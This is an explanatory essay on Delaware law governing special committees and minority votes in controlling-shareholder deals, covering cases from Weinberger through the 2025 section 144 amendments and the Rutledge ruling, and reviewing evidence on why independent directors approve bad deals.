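*Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, traces how the law came to reward the use of special committees. The history begins with *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), in which a parent company bought out a subsidiary's other shareholders without independent bargaining. The court held that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for such divided loyalties and that the controlling shareholder had to prove the deal entirely fair. It added in a footnote that the result might have been entirely different if independent directors had negotiated for the subsidiary, but it didn't specify what legal benefit a company would get for using independent directors.

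*Kahn v. Lynch* settled in 1994 that approval by an independent committee, or by a majority of the minority shareholders, shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiffs, but that the judge still had to examine whether the deal was fair. The benefit was small. In a civil trial, each side tries to show that its account is more likely than not, so the burden decides the case only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and shifting it doesn't avoid a trial. Strine later wrote that the main worry in *Lynch* was that the controlling shareholder could have bypassed the committee.

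Controlling shareholders had no clear reason to offer both protections. Strine compared them to a teenager who may go to the cinema after finishing either her maths or her English homework, and who will therefore do only one. A minority vote might also block the deal, so a controlling shareholder who offered one as well as a committee took a risk for no certain legal gain.

Perelman had offered both a special committee and a minority vote, and holders of 65% of the minority shares had approved the deal. Strine ruled in 2013 that the business judgment rule therefore applied. He reasoned that scattered shareholders need a committee to bargain for them and a vote so they can reject the deal if the committee bargains badly. With both, the process resembles a sale to an outsider, which the board negotiates and the shareholders approve.

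The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in its 2014 *MFW* decision. The controlling shareholder had to promise both protections from the start. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its advisers, able to reject the deal definitively, and careful in negotiating the price. The vote had to be informed and free of coercion. If the documents clearly showed all this, a judge could dismiss a suit before the costly exchange of evidence began.

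*MFW* concerned a freeze-out, and lawyers disagreed about whether other deals with a controlling shareholder also needed both protections. In April 2024, *Match* held that any such deal needed both to qualify for the business judgment rule if it gave the controlling shareholder a benefit the others did not share. Less than a year later, the legislature reversed that result.

| | Committee alone or minority vote alone | Both |
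|---|---|---|
| *Lynch* (1994) | Plaintiffs must prove the deal unfair | Unsettled |
| *MFW* (2014), freeze-outs | Plaintiffs must prove the deal unfair | Business judgment rule |
| *Match* (2024), other deals with a controlling shareholder | Plaintiffs must prove the deal unfair | Business judgment rule |
| SB 21 (2025), freeze-outs | No safe harbour, so the deal must be fair | Safe from fiduciary claims |
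| SB 21 (2025), other deals with a controlling shareholder | Safe from fiduciary claims | Safe from fiduciary claims |

### What section 144 now requires

SB 21 passed the Delaware Senate by 20 votes to 0 and the House by 32 to 7, and the governor signed it on March 25, 2025. It rewrote section 144 of the Delaware Code. Outside freeze-outs, a committee's approval now prevents shareholders from winning damages or an injunction against directors, officers or the controlling shareholder for breach of fiduciary duty, on these conditions:

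- The committee has at least two members, and the board has determined that each of them is disinterested.
- The board has expressly given the committee power to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and to reject it.
- All the members know the material facts, including the controlling shareholder's interest.
- A majority of the disinterested members approve the deal, or recommend it, in good faith and without gross negligence.

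None of the conditions concerns the price. If a committee bargains honestly but with ordinary carelessness, and the company pays $117 million for something worth $100 million, the deal is still protected.

The last condition also relaxes the rule from *Match*. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in a footnote in *Rutledge* that even if a judge finds the board was wrong to consider a member disinterested, the judge must now respect the committee's decision if most of the disinterested members approved it. On Match's committee, the approval of McInerney's two colleagues would have been enough. On a committee of two, the wording seems to allow a deal to qualify with the approval of a single disinterested director.

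Delaware judges are stricter with committees that decide whether a company should pursue a lawsuit against its own directors. In a January 2026 case about the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, McCormick refused to let such a committee end the suit because one of the committee's two members had ties to a defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate*.

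Minority votes also became easier to win. *MFW* had required a majority of all the minority shares, but the statute requires only a majority of the votes that disinterested shareholders cast. If they own 100 million shares and vote 60 million, just over 30 million yes votes are enough, where *MFW* would have required more than 50 million. In a tender offer, shares that holders do not sell count as votes against. The controlling shareholder also no longer has to promise the vote from the start, as long as the terms make the deal conditional on it by the time they go to shareholders.

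The statute narrows who counts as a controlling shareholder. Judges could previously include someone with a small stake if that person actually controlled the company or the deal. The definition now excludes anyone with less than a third of the votes, unless that person has the right to choose most of the board.

The safe harbour does not stop shareholders from suing anyone who knowingly aided and abetted a breach by directors, so a bank that misled a committee, as RBC misled Rural/Metro's directors, could still be liable.

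### A wind project in Idaho

In the test case, Clearway Energy had bought an asset connected to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder, Clearway Energy Group. The parties priced it at $107 million, and the deal closed at $117 million. A committee had approved the deal, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it, and *Match* had made such deals harder to defend. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, sued six weeks after the governor signed SB 21, alleging that the company had overpaid and that the new law was unconstitutional.

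It is easy to see why a parent might want its subsidiary to overpay. As the buyer's largest owner, the parent bears part of the cost itself, but the other shareholders pay the rest:

$$\text{parent's net gain} = \text{amount overpaid} \times (1 - \text{parent's share of the subsidiary})$$

If the parent owns 60% and the subsidiary overpays by $10 million, the parent gains $4 million and the other shareholders lose $4 million.

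Rutledge argued that Delaware's constitution protects the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies for breaches of duty. He relied on a 1951 case in which judges refused to let the legislature move a wife's claim for financial support from that court to one with weaker remedies. He also argued that the law cancelled a claim he already had, because it applied to past deals unless someone had sued by February 17, 2025.

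The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims and that the legislature had only changed the rules for deciding them. The legislature had made a similar change after *Van Gorkom*, when it let companies free directors from paying for careless decisions. On the past deals, the court reasoned that Rutledge had at most an expectation that the old law would continue, and that he could still try to show that the committee had not met the new conditions.

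So a shareholder can sue but usually has no remedy if the committee qualifies. The judges decided only whether the legislature had the power to make this choice, not whether the choice was a good one or whether Clearway's committee had done its job.

### The case for a single protection

Supporters of SB 21 mainly want predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the law as an answer to the uncertainty that followed *Match* and similar rulings. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) welcomes clearer rules for planning deals. Debevoise had a stake because it had advised Match's committee and defended its members in court.

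The complaint concerns a real cost, since even a weak suit over a fair deal can be worth paying to settle. Suppose shareholders who sue have a 5% chance of winning $40 million at trial, and the defence would cost $6 million. The defendants would expect to save money by settling for anything under $8 million, and three-quarters of that is the cost of the defence. If a judge can dismiss the suit early, it loses most of its settlement value. Under *Match*, companies could get early dismissal only if they had also held a minority vote, which is slow and expensive for a subsidiary that trades with its parent all the time.

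A committee may also be in a stronger position in these deals than in a freeze-out. If Clearway's committee had refused the wind asset, the company would have kept its money, and the parent could not have gone to the shareholders with a tender offer. This makes the statute's distinction more reasonable than it first looks, although a parent that chooses the directors can still replace them later.

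Another argument is about Delaware's own incentives. The law firm Fenwick's *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the ruling to fears of "DExit", the departure of companies to other states. Delaware competes for companies, and a controlling shareholder has far more say than small shareholders in where a company is incorporated. The state is therefore tempted to please the controlling shareholders its courts are supposed to check, much as a bank is tempted to please the managers who hire it.

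### What shareholders gave up

Opponents called the law unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware's legal tradition, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* by Neff, Gerber and colleagues. Law professors filed briefs on both sides of the case.

Strine's 2013 reasoning is still a strong argument against relying on a committee alone. He called the committee and the shareholder vote incomplete by themselves and "not substitutes", because the vote protects shareholders when the committee fails. In a purchase like Clearway's, shareholders usually have no vote and no other way to refuse the deal. They keep their shares, and unlike shareholders bought out in a freeze-out, they can't ask a judge to set the value of those shares. If the committee was weak, a lawsuit was their main protection.

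Early dismissal ends baseless suits before the defence becomes expensive, but it can also end sound ones before the plaintiffs have seen the evidence that would prove them. How much this matters depends on how often committees approve bad deals, which the statute does not address. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to obtain the approval of a committee "and/or" the minority shareholders. A company that wants the legal protection most easily will usually choose the committee, because it can pick the committee's members but not the shareholders who vote.

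### The first rulings under the new law

Judges have begun to apply section 144's rules on director independence. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, judges must presume that the director is disinterested. When a deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also check the director's independence from that shareholder. Only "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship can overcome the presumption. Nomination by the controlling shareholder is not enough. Under section 144, judges might have presumed that Slovin was disinterested, since he met the exchange's rules, though he stepped down from Perelman's committee anyway.

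In *Ayers v. Foley*, decided on June 15, 2026, shareholders challenged the directors' own pay and a $50 million share award to the company's founder and chairman. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed part of the case, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026). *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) notes that bare allegations of business relationships, shared board seats or joint investments in sports teams did not rebut Section 144's heightened presumption of independence. Bouchard, Darby and Lu, in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, conclude that challenging a director's independence at the start of a case is now materially harder.

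*Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided on August 26, 2026, concerned the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands for $4.875 a share. The buyer, Sababa, belonged to the chief executive's father. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* recounts the shareholders' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. Soon after becoming interim chief executive, the son sent his family's investment firm an internal analysis that valued the company at $9.73 a share, while its shares traded at $3.84. The father and Sababa then built a 19.8% stake, and Sababa made its bid.

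The board formed a special committee and asked the son to promise not to leak anything more. He refused and later resigned as chief executive but remained a director. The board kept sending him the committee's materials and let him attend a meeting about the bid. The proxy statement told shareholders that he had received no information about the process. One of the committee's three members, the executive chairman, had earned about $2 million in fees for serving on one of the father's boards. On the day the board approved the sale, he obtained a $1.4 million consulting contract with the company and the buyer.

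Sababa's stake was too small to make it a controlling shareholder under the statute, so either form of approval could have protected the sale, even though it was a buyout. The court held that neither did because, on the alleged facts, the board had been recklessly indifferent to further leaks, and the 81% of eligible shareholders who voted yes had relied on a misleading proxy statement. The case can go ahead against the son and the executive chairman, but the court dismissed the claims against the five outside directors because the company's charter excused them from paying damages for carelessness.

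## Why independent directors approve bad deals

A special committee can meet every condition in section 144 of the Delaware Code and still approve a bad deal. Its members may consider only the deal the controlling shareholder proposed, hope for more work from whoever appointed them, or bargain hard using falsified numbers. The remedy depends on which of these went wrong, because more independent directors would not have helped a committee that had the wrong forecasts.

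### Southern Peru and the Mexican mines

The mining group Grupo México owned 54% of Southern Peru Copper, a company listed in New York. In February 2004 it proposed that Southern Peru buy another of the group's companies, Minera México, and pay with about $3.05 billion of new shares. Minera's shares weren't listed, so they had no market price. Minera had also recently missed debt payments, while Southern Peru had almost no debt.

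In *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Strine (2011) acknowledged that the committee set up by Southern Peru's board appeared well qualified and well advised. Its four members were a former takeover lawyer, an economist with a doctorate in finance, an executive who had managed an airline, and a former Mexican official who had co-founded an investment bank. They hired Goldman Sachs, a leading law firm and mining consultants who visited the mines. Goldman's fee was flat, so it would earn the same if the committee rejected the purchase. But the board had asked the committee only to "evaluate" the purchase, and the committee's members were never quite sure that they were allowed to negotiate.

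By the time Goldman presented its first valuations in June, Grupo México was asking for $3.147 billion.

| How Goldman valued Minera | Result |
|---|---|
| DCF with the most favourable assumptions and Minera's own forecasts | $3.05 billion |
| The same assumptions, with the consultants' forecasts | $2.41 billion |
| Middle assumptions, with the consultants' forecasts | $1.7 billion |
| Southern Peru's market ratios applied to Minera | $1.1–1.7 billion |
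| Grupo México's own market value, less its other businesses | $0.2–1.3 billion |

Goldman compared what Southern Peru would give, $3.1 billion, with what it would get, at most $1.7 billion. Goldman left this comparison out of all its later presentations.

### How $1.7 billion came to look like enough

Twelve days later Goldman applied the same DCF method to Southern Peru itself. It got $2.06 billion, although investors were valuing the company at $3.19 billion. One member testified that the result had "somewhat comforted" the committee. If Southern Peru's shares were really worth less than their market price, paying with them would cost less than it seemed. The committee and Goldman began to compare the two companies' estimated values with each other and stopped comparing Minera's value with the price. Southern Peru had 80 million shares, so on the June figures an even exchange would have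 been:

$$80\text{ million} \times \frac{1.70}{2.06} \approx 66\text{ million new shares}$$

At the market price of just under $40, those 66 million shares were worth $2.63 billion. The committee could now justify paying more than $900 million extra for Minera, even though Goldman's estimate of its value had not changed.

The method has some logic, and Grupo México defended it at trial as the only way to compare like with like. When a company pays for a merger in shares, its old shareholders own part of the combined business afterward, and the size of their part depends on the two businesses' relative values. If Goldman's estimates were right and Southern Peru's other shareholders intended to hold their shares forever, issuing 66 million new shares would have left them no better or worse off.

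Strine answered that Southern Peru could have sold new shares for cash. Grupo México did not dispute that they would have sold at the market price, which was a generous concession, since the sale would have nearly doubled the number of shares. So the company could have raised $2.63 billion, bought Minera for $1.7 billion and kept the rest. If the committee truly thought investors were overpaying for Southern Peru, it could also have invited Grupo México to buy the company at a premium, but no member suggested this. Grupo México might well have refused. It would then have had to explain why it wanted to combine the two businesses only as the seller, and the committee might have learned how short of money Grupo México was.

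Strine attributed this to a "controlled mindset". The directors assumed that the controlling shareholder's proposal was the only deal available, so they spent their effort trying to make it acceptable.

Other parts of the analysis moved in the same direction. Engineers drew up better plans for Minera's mines, and Goldman added the extra output to its forecasts. Nobody did the same for Southern Peru, although the consultants had told the committee that its mines had room for improvement too. Goldman also valued Minera at a multiple of its expected 2005 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Comparable companies had a median multiple of 4.8, but Goldman used multiples of 5.6 to 6.5, which it took from Southern Peru. Minera's expected earnings were $622 million and its debt was about $1 billion, so the choice mattered a great deal:

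$$4.8 \times 622 - 1{,}000 \approx 1{,}986\text{ million} \qquad\text{but}\qquad 6.5 \times 622 - 1{,}000 = 3{,}043\text{ million}$$

### Eight months of bargaining

The committee did eventually negotiate. In July it offered 52 million shares, then worth $2.1 billion. Grupo México asked for more than 80 million, then came down to 67 million and stayed there. The committee agreed in October, and a correction later raised the number to 67.2 million. The committee gave up its demands for a minority vote and for a right to walk away if the share price moved by more than 20%. In return, Grupo México lowered the limit on Minera's debt by $105 million and had Southern Peru pay a $100 million dividend, more than half of which went to Grupo México.

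The committee had also insisted on fixing the number of shares, while Grupo México had wanted to fix their dollar value. The members feared that if Southern Peru's share price fell, a fixed dollar value would force the company to issue more shares. The price rose instead, and when the deal closed in April 2005 the new shares were worth $3.75 billion. Strine calculated in a footnote that if the committee had accepted Grupo México's demand of May 2004, Southern Peru would have issued about 14.5 million fewer shares, a difference worth some $810 million at closing.

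Part of that was bad luck, since the fixed number of shares would have looked wise if the price had fallen. But the directors had time to reconsider before the shareholders voted in March. By then Southern Peru's 2004 earnings had beaten Goldman's forecast by 37%, and Minera's had fallen slightly short. The committee's only response was a phone call in which one member, Harold Handelsman, asked Goldman whether anything had happened to make the deal unfair, and Goldman said no.

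Strine ordered Grupo México to give back $1.263 billion. He averaged three estimates of Minera's value, using assumptions that favoured Grupo México, and compared the result with what Southern Peru had paid. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Americas Mining Corporation v. Theriault* (Holland, 2012). By then the damages were $1.347 billion, or just over $2 billion with interest, and the plaintiff's lawyers received more than $304 million of that total. The committee's members paid nothing. Strine had dismissed them before trial because nobody had shown that they were disloyal, and the company's charter excused carelessness.

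The trial record was incomplete because many of the committee's minutes never came into evidence and the Goldman banker who had advised the committee refused to testify. We therefore know much more about what the committee looked at than about what its members said to each other. Strine inferred the "controlled mindset" from the documents, and it fits them well. The usual explanations for approving a bad deal don't apply, because the bank had no contingent fee and the plaintiff accepted that three of the four members were independent.

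### A director who needed a favour

Handelsman, the exception, worked for the family that owned Cerro, a company with 14% of Southern Peru. Cerro had more to lose from a bad purchase than any small shareholder, which ought to have made him the toughest negotiator on the committee. But Cerro wanted to sell its shares, and it could not sell them quickly unless Southern Peru registered them with the SEC, a decision Grupo México controlled.

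Cerro got its registration rights on the day the committee approved the purchase. Ten weeks after the closing, it sold all its shares at about $40.60, while they were trading at $43 to $44. Goldman pointed out the conflict on the morning of the committee's vote, and Handelsman abstained, but by then he had been negotiating for months. Strine believed Handelsman had acted in good faith but had become much less willing to say no, because a refusal would have left Cerro stuck with its shares.

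### Jobs after the deal

A more common favour is a job at another of the controlling shareholder's companies. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin, 2019) studied 88 freeze-outs of Delaware companies announced from 2000 to 2014 and the 222 directors who sat on their special committees. Forty-five of the directors, or 20.3%, had also served as a director or senior executive of another company under the same controlling shareholder, and 36% of the controlling shareholders had such a link with at least one committee member.

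Repeat relationships between directors and controlling shareholders were more common when the shareholder had more posts to offer. When the controlling shareholder was an individual who had controlled several public companies, 22 of 50 committee members had a second post with that person. Among controlling shareholders with only one public company, 4.5% had a repeat relationship with a director.

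One of the 88 deals was Ronald Perelman's purchase of M&F Worldwide, which Delaware's courts made the model for similar deals. Three months after the deal closed, the committee's chairman, Paul Meister, became a director of Scientific Games, in which Perelman owned 34%. He later became president of Perelman's own firm. Viet Dinh, another member, joined the board of Perelman's cosmetics company Revlon within a year. A third, Carl Webb, had held senior posts at Perelman's companies until 2002. Shareholders objected to Dinh's Revlon seat, but Strine held that it would matter only if someone had offered it to him, or at least discussed it with him, before the committee approved the deal.

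Lin objects that a director can expect a reward without anyone mentioning it, for instance after seeing earlier committee members get one. Median pay for a director of a large or medium-sized US company was about $203,000 in 2017. If being agreeable raised a director's chance of a five-year seat by ten percentage points, it would be worth about $100,000 on average. By comparison, a committee member with 10,000 shares would gain $10,000 by negotiating an extra dollar a share for everyone. A freeze-out makes the imbalance worse because the other shareholders sell their shares and leave, while the controlling shareholder will still have board seats to fill.

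None of this shows that a director accepted a low price in exchange for a post. Lin's 20.3% includes people like Webb, whose other posts came before the deal. A controlling shareholder may also rehire directors because they are good at the work, and a director who negotiates stubbornly might impress them. The sample contains only completed deals, so it can't be used to compare these directors' later careers with those of directors who blocked a deal. However, the true share is probably higher, because posts at private companies often leave no public record.

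Concern for their reputations might push directors the other way. Lin cites research in which directors who opted their companies out of anti-takeover laws, which protect managers, later received more board seats. But other researchers found that directors of companies that had backdated stock options, or had done much worse than their rivals, won new seats about as easily as other directors. So directors may get some credit for being tough but little punishment for being lax.

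Judges have mostly looked at directors' past and present ties, but they become suspicious about future ones when there is concrete evidence. In a case about the music company Orchard Enterprises, a committee member had asked for a consulting contract while negotiating the freeze-out, and the Court of Chancery thought he might not have been independent.

### Directors hired for a bankruptcy

The same dependence appears in bankruptcy, where creditors are the principals. Suppose a private-equity firm takes a lot of money out of a company it owns, and the company then can't pay its debts. The company may have a claim against its owner, and anything it recovers would go to the creditors. The existing directors can't credibly decide whether to pursue the claim, because the owner chose them. So the board appoints one or two new directors, typically former bankruptcy lawyers, bankers or traders in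 distressed debt, and puts them in charge of the claim. But shareholders usually choose these new directors too, without consulting the creditors.

The shoe retailer Nine West appointed two new directors in 2017. Creditors alleged that its owner, Sycamore Partners, had looted more than $1 billion. The new directors had no earlier ties to either company, and the bankruptcy court let them take control of the claims. They blocked the creditors from suing on their own and settled for about $105 million. That was a reasonable sum if the claims had a 10% chance of succeeding. But if the chance was 30%, the claims were worth about $300 million, and the creditors gave up almost $200 million by settling.

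Among large companies that filed for Chapter 11 (the US procedure for reorganising a company's debts), the share claiming to have an independent director rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019. Private-equity funds controlled about half of the companies that appointed bankruptcy specialists to their boards. In about half of the cases, the new directors investigated claims against insiders, negotiated a quick settlement and asked the judge to approve it.

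Unsecured creditors, who have no claim on any particular asset and usually stand to lose the most, recovered on average 20% less when a company had such directors. The estimate adjusts for differences between the companies and their bankruptcies, but it still may not measure the directors' effect. Companies that appoint them may be in deeper trouble than their accounts show, in which case their creditors would have recovered less anyway.

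Defenders of the practice also argue that speed is worth paying for. A retailer that spends two years in court may lose its suppliers and customers, which would leave its employees without jobs and its creditors with less to divide. They say an expert who has been through many bankruptcies can tell a strong claim from a nuisance claim faster than a committee of angry lenders can. If so, creditors might recover less on the claim, but the business might be more likely to survive.

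But the experts' careers give creditors a reason to worry. A small group of people take these posts repeatedly, with a median of 13 directorships each, and they have strong ties to two leading bankruptcy law firms. The posts are short, and most of the demand comes from private-equity funds and a handful of law firms. A director with no past tie to the owner can therefore still have a reason to favor that owner, so that other owners will hire them. Courts usually ask whether a director already has a relationship with the person under review, which would not reveal this incentive.

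### Friends

Courts find it harder to weigh a friendship than a salary. In 2021 the payments company Block, then called Square, bought most of the music-streaming service Tidal for about $300 million. The seller was a group led by the musician Jay-Z, a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A committee of independent directors approved the purchase even though it knew Tidal was losing money. A pension fund that owned Block shares sued.

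Chancellor McCormick dismissed the suit in 2023. The purchase seemed to her a terrible business decision, but the fund had not alleged facts suggesting that the directors acted in bad faith. Dorsey was the one with the friendship, and a director's independence legally depends on whether that director was free to refuse the deal. A committee can therefore count as independent even if it goes along with a chief executive's enthusiasm for a friend's company.

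McCormick reached the opposite result in *Tornetta v. Musk*, where Tesla's negotiators were themselves friends of Elon Musk. The case concerned Musk's 2018 pay package. O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, puts its initial value at around $56 billion. The chairman of Tesla's compensation committee had known Musk for 15 years. Another director who worked on the package regularly went on holiday with Musk's family, and Tesla's general counsel, who helped run the process, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Although Musk owned only about 22% of Tesla, McCormick concluded in January 2024 that he had controlled this particular transaction, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. She also found that he had failed to prove it fair, and she cancelled the whole package.

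Tesla then sent its shareholders a copy of her opinion and asked them to vote on the package again. A majority of the disinterested shares voted yes in June 2024. McCormick refused to change her decision. According to the law firm Katten, she reasoned that a company can't introduce shareholder approval as a defence after the trial. She also found the new proxy statement misleading.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package. Bell, Kristy and Grasso report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that the plaintiff received $1 in nominal damages. The justices objected to the remedy because cancelling the package left Musk unpaid for six years of work. On whether the directors had done anything wrong, they wrote only that they had "varying views". The court therefore neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's findings about friendship,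 which remain one judge's reasoning.

They may matter less in future. A shareholder with Musk's 22% would not normally count as a controlling shareholder under the 2025 statute, so a similar case today would probably depend on whether the directors were disinterested.

### The fruit company's two sets of forecasts

The committee at Dole Food was independent and active. In 2013 David Murdock, who ran the company and owned 40% of it, offered $12 a share for the rest. The offer required approval from an independent committee and from most of the unaffiliated shareholders, according to Quimbee's *In re Dole Food Co., Inc., Stockholder Litigation*. The committee negotiated the price up to $13.50, and the shareholders approved the deal, though only 50.9% of the eligible shares voted for it.

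JD Supra's *In re Dole Food Co., Inc.; A Going-Private Primer* recounts that the committee was given false numbers. Murdock and Michael Carter, Dole's president and general counsel, withheld projected cost savings and revenue from it. Carter gave the committee low forecasts, then met secretly the next day with Murdock's advisers and the banks financing the purchase and gave them higher, more accurate ones. The banks needed the forecasts that were hidden from the sellers because they wanted to know that the loan could be repaid. The two men had also deliberately pushed down Dole's share price beforehand, which made any offer look more generous.

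Vice Chancellor Laster, the judge in the Rural/Metro case, ruled against both men in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Dole Food Co., Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2015). He praised the committee, whose members and bank had realised that Carter's forecasts were unreliable and had gone to great lengths to build better ones. But they could not make up for everything they had not been told. Laster wrote that the committee could not overcome fraud, in a passage that the plaintiffs' lawyers at Grant & Eisenhofer (2015) quoted in their victory announcement. Skadden's *Dole Ruling Serves as Cautionary Tale for Take-Private Deals* (2015) stresses that he found unfair dealing although the company had used the protections recommended in *MFW*.

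Murdock and Carter had to pay $148 million, or $2.74 a share. On that reckoning the shareholders could have had $16.24:

$$\frac{13.50 - 12.00}{16.24 - 12.00} = \frac{1.50}{4.24} \approx 35\%$$

So the 12.5% increase that the committee appeared to have won made up about a third of the first offer's shortfall. Laster also accepted that $13.50 was arguably within the range of fair prices, so a bank could honestly have called it fair even though shareholders would still have lost $2.74 a share.

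Dole also shows why several layers of review can protect people less than they seem to. Suppose that a bank, a committee and the shareholders would each let through 30% of bad deals. If they make their mistakes for unrelated reasons, a bad deal gets past all three only 2.7% of the time:

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

If all three rely on the same false forecast, their mistakes coincide, and the chance that a bad deal gets past all of them could be as high as 30%. At Dole, the committee had the experience to distrust the forecasts, but the shareholders had to rely on what the company sent them when they voted.

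### Committees that said no

Cases that reach a judgment are a biased sample, because nobody sues over a deal that a committee stopped. Lin quotes a Delaware judge who wrote in 2010 that experience showed special committees "can negotiate effectively with controllers" and reject their offers.

In July 2008 the drug company Roche, which owned 56% of the biotechnology firm Genentech, offered $89 a share for the rest. Genentech's special committee refused three weeks later, saying the offer substantially undervalued the company. In January 2009 Roche bypassed the committee by making a tender offer directly to shareholders at a lower price, $86.50. A committee's refusal is weaker when the buyer can do this. The committee told shareholders not to sell, and it had good reason to hold out because results from an important cancer-drug trial were due within months. Roche raised its offer to $93 and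 then to $95, which the committee accepted in March. The final offer was $6 a share higher than the one the committee had refused, which added almost $3 billion to the total price.

The committee's resistance worked there even though its refusal was not final, perhaps because shareholders trusted it enough to keep their shares. The committee also had the trial to wait for. A committee with nothing similar to wait for might have found it harder to persuade shareholders to turn down cash during a financial crisis.

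Price increases are weaker evidence than refusals, because a buyer who expects to haggle can start low and let the committee win. Dole's committee won a bigger percentage increase than Genentech's did. But some increases are too large to dismiss this way. The Dolan family offered $27 a share for the cable company Cablevision in October 2006 and $30 the following January. The committee rejected the higher bid, and in May 2007 the family agreed to pay $36.26, a third more than its first offer. This happened even though, as Lin reports, Charles Dolan had invested his own money in a fund founded by one of Cablevision's "independent" directors.

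Cablevision's other shareholders then voted the deal down because they thought $36.26 was still too little. At the end of 2008, their shares traded at less than half that price.

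## What happens when the reviewer is chosen, paid or checked differently

Cablevision's other shareholders could stop the Dolan family's buyout because it needed their approval. Lawmakers, judges and researchers have also changed who picks the reviewer, who pays, and whether anyone checks the work afterwards. The strongest evidence on the effects of such changes comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

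### Adding a shareholder vote

Before 2013, fewer than 40% of freeze-outs depended on a majority-of-the-minority vote, though independent committees were already the norm. That year, Delaware's *MFW* ruling offered lenient court review to controlling shareholders who accepted both. Restrepo (2021), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that the share of freeze-outs with a vote then rose to more than 80%, but premiums, the target's share-price gains and the amount by which buyers raised their first offers did not change significantly.

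Supporters of *MFW* can take this as good news, because judges stopped examining the price in most freeze-outs and shareholders got no less for their shares. A sceptic can reply that shareholders gained the power to refuse almost every deal and it earned them nothing. The two changes came together, so the study measures only their sum:

$$\text{change in premium} = \text{effect of the vote} + \text{effect of lenient review} \approx 0$$

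Both effects may be close to zero, or the vote may have raised premiums by, say, five percentage points while lenient review lowered them by five. Restrepo leans towards the view that strict judges already protected shareholders before 2013, and that the vote and the committee now provide similar protection.

In principle the two effects can be separated, because some controlling shareholders offered a vote even before the ruling. The ruling changed only the court's review of deals like theirs, so their premiums should have fallen if lenient review does harm. But freeze-outs are rare, and Restrepo warns that even the undivided sample is small, so a real change of a few points could go unnoticed in it. Controlling shareholders also choose whether to offer a vote, and those who expect to lose one have a reason not to.

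Some critics feared that investors would block good deals to extract a higher price. Completion rates did not fall significantly, so there is no sign that this happened often, or that shareholders began to reject many bad deals. Because these deals had both a committee and a vote, the study lends no support to Delaware's 2025 rule that a committee alone is enough outside freeze-outs.

### Strict and lenient judges

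For about four years, a controlling shareholder in Delaware could choose how closely a judge would review its buyout. Judges applied the entire fairness test to mergers, but a June 2001 ruling exempted tender offers unless the buyer coerced or misled shareholders, although both routes end with the controlling shareholder owning the whole company. The special committee could veto a merger but could only advise shareholders about a tender offer.

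Subramanian (2005), in *Fixing Freezeouts*, compared two buyouts of media companies that took different routes within a few months of each other.

| | Cox Communications | Fox Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The two Cox sisters | News Corporation |
| Route | Merger, strict review | Tender offer, lenient review |
| Premium in the first offer | 16% | 7.4% |
| Final premium | 26% | 17.6% |

When the sisters offered $32 a share, Cox's committee demanded $38, walked away several times and settled for $34.75. News Corporation announced that it might go ahead regardless of what Fox's committee thought, and the committee at first took no position. If Fox's shareholders had received the same 26% premium as Cox's, they would have received another $504 million.

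Both buyers raised their premium by about ten percentage points, so almost all of the difference was already in the opening offers. A buyer who expects a judge to examine the price may start higher. If so, the improvement a committee negotiates is a poor measure of how well shareholders are protected.

Two deals are weak evidence, but averages from a larger sample showed the same pattern. *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) studied 146 freeze-outs of Delaware companies announced from June 2001 to May 2013. It split the period at June 2005, when Strine suggested in a ruling on the Cox buyout that judges should treat both routes alike, with lenient review only for deals that had both a committee's approval and a minority vote. The remark was not binding, but lawyers evidently noticed it, because the share of freeze-outs that used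 a tender offer fell from 30% to 20%.

| | Tender offers, before | Mergers, before | Tender offers, after | Mergers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | 24 | 55 | 13 | 53 |
| Average gain for shareholders | 18.3% | 41.4% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Needed the other shareholders' approval | 83% | 33% | 85% | 50% |

The gain is how much the target's shares rose relative to the market, from 30 trading days before the announcement to one day after it. The approval row counts tender offers that depended on the buyer reaching 90% of the shares, a condition that has a similar effect to a vote. Before June 2005, buyers also raised their first offers by an average of 20% in mergers, compared with 9% in tender offers.

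After Strine's remark the gap disappeared. Restrepo and Subramanian conclude that the prospect of stricter review made buyers pay more in tender offers. Their averages support this less than it seems:

$$(21.7-18.3)-(19.9-41.4) = 3.4+21.5 = 24.9\text{ points}$$

Shareholders in tender offers gained only 3.4 points, so the gap closed mainly because shareholders in mergers got much less than before. The method assumes that whatever hurt mergers, perhaps the financial crisis, would have hurt tender offers equally if Strine had said nothing. That could be right, but 13 tender offers is a small sample to base it on.

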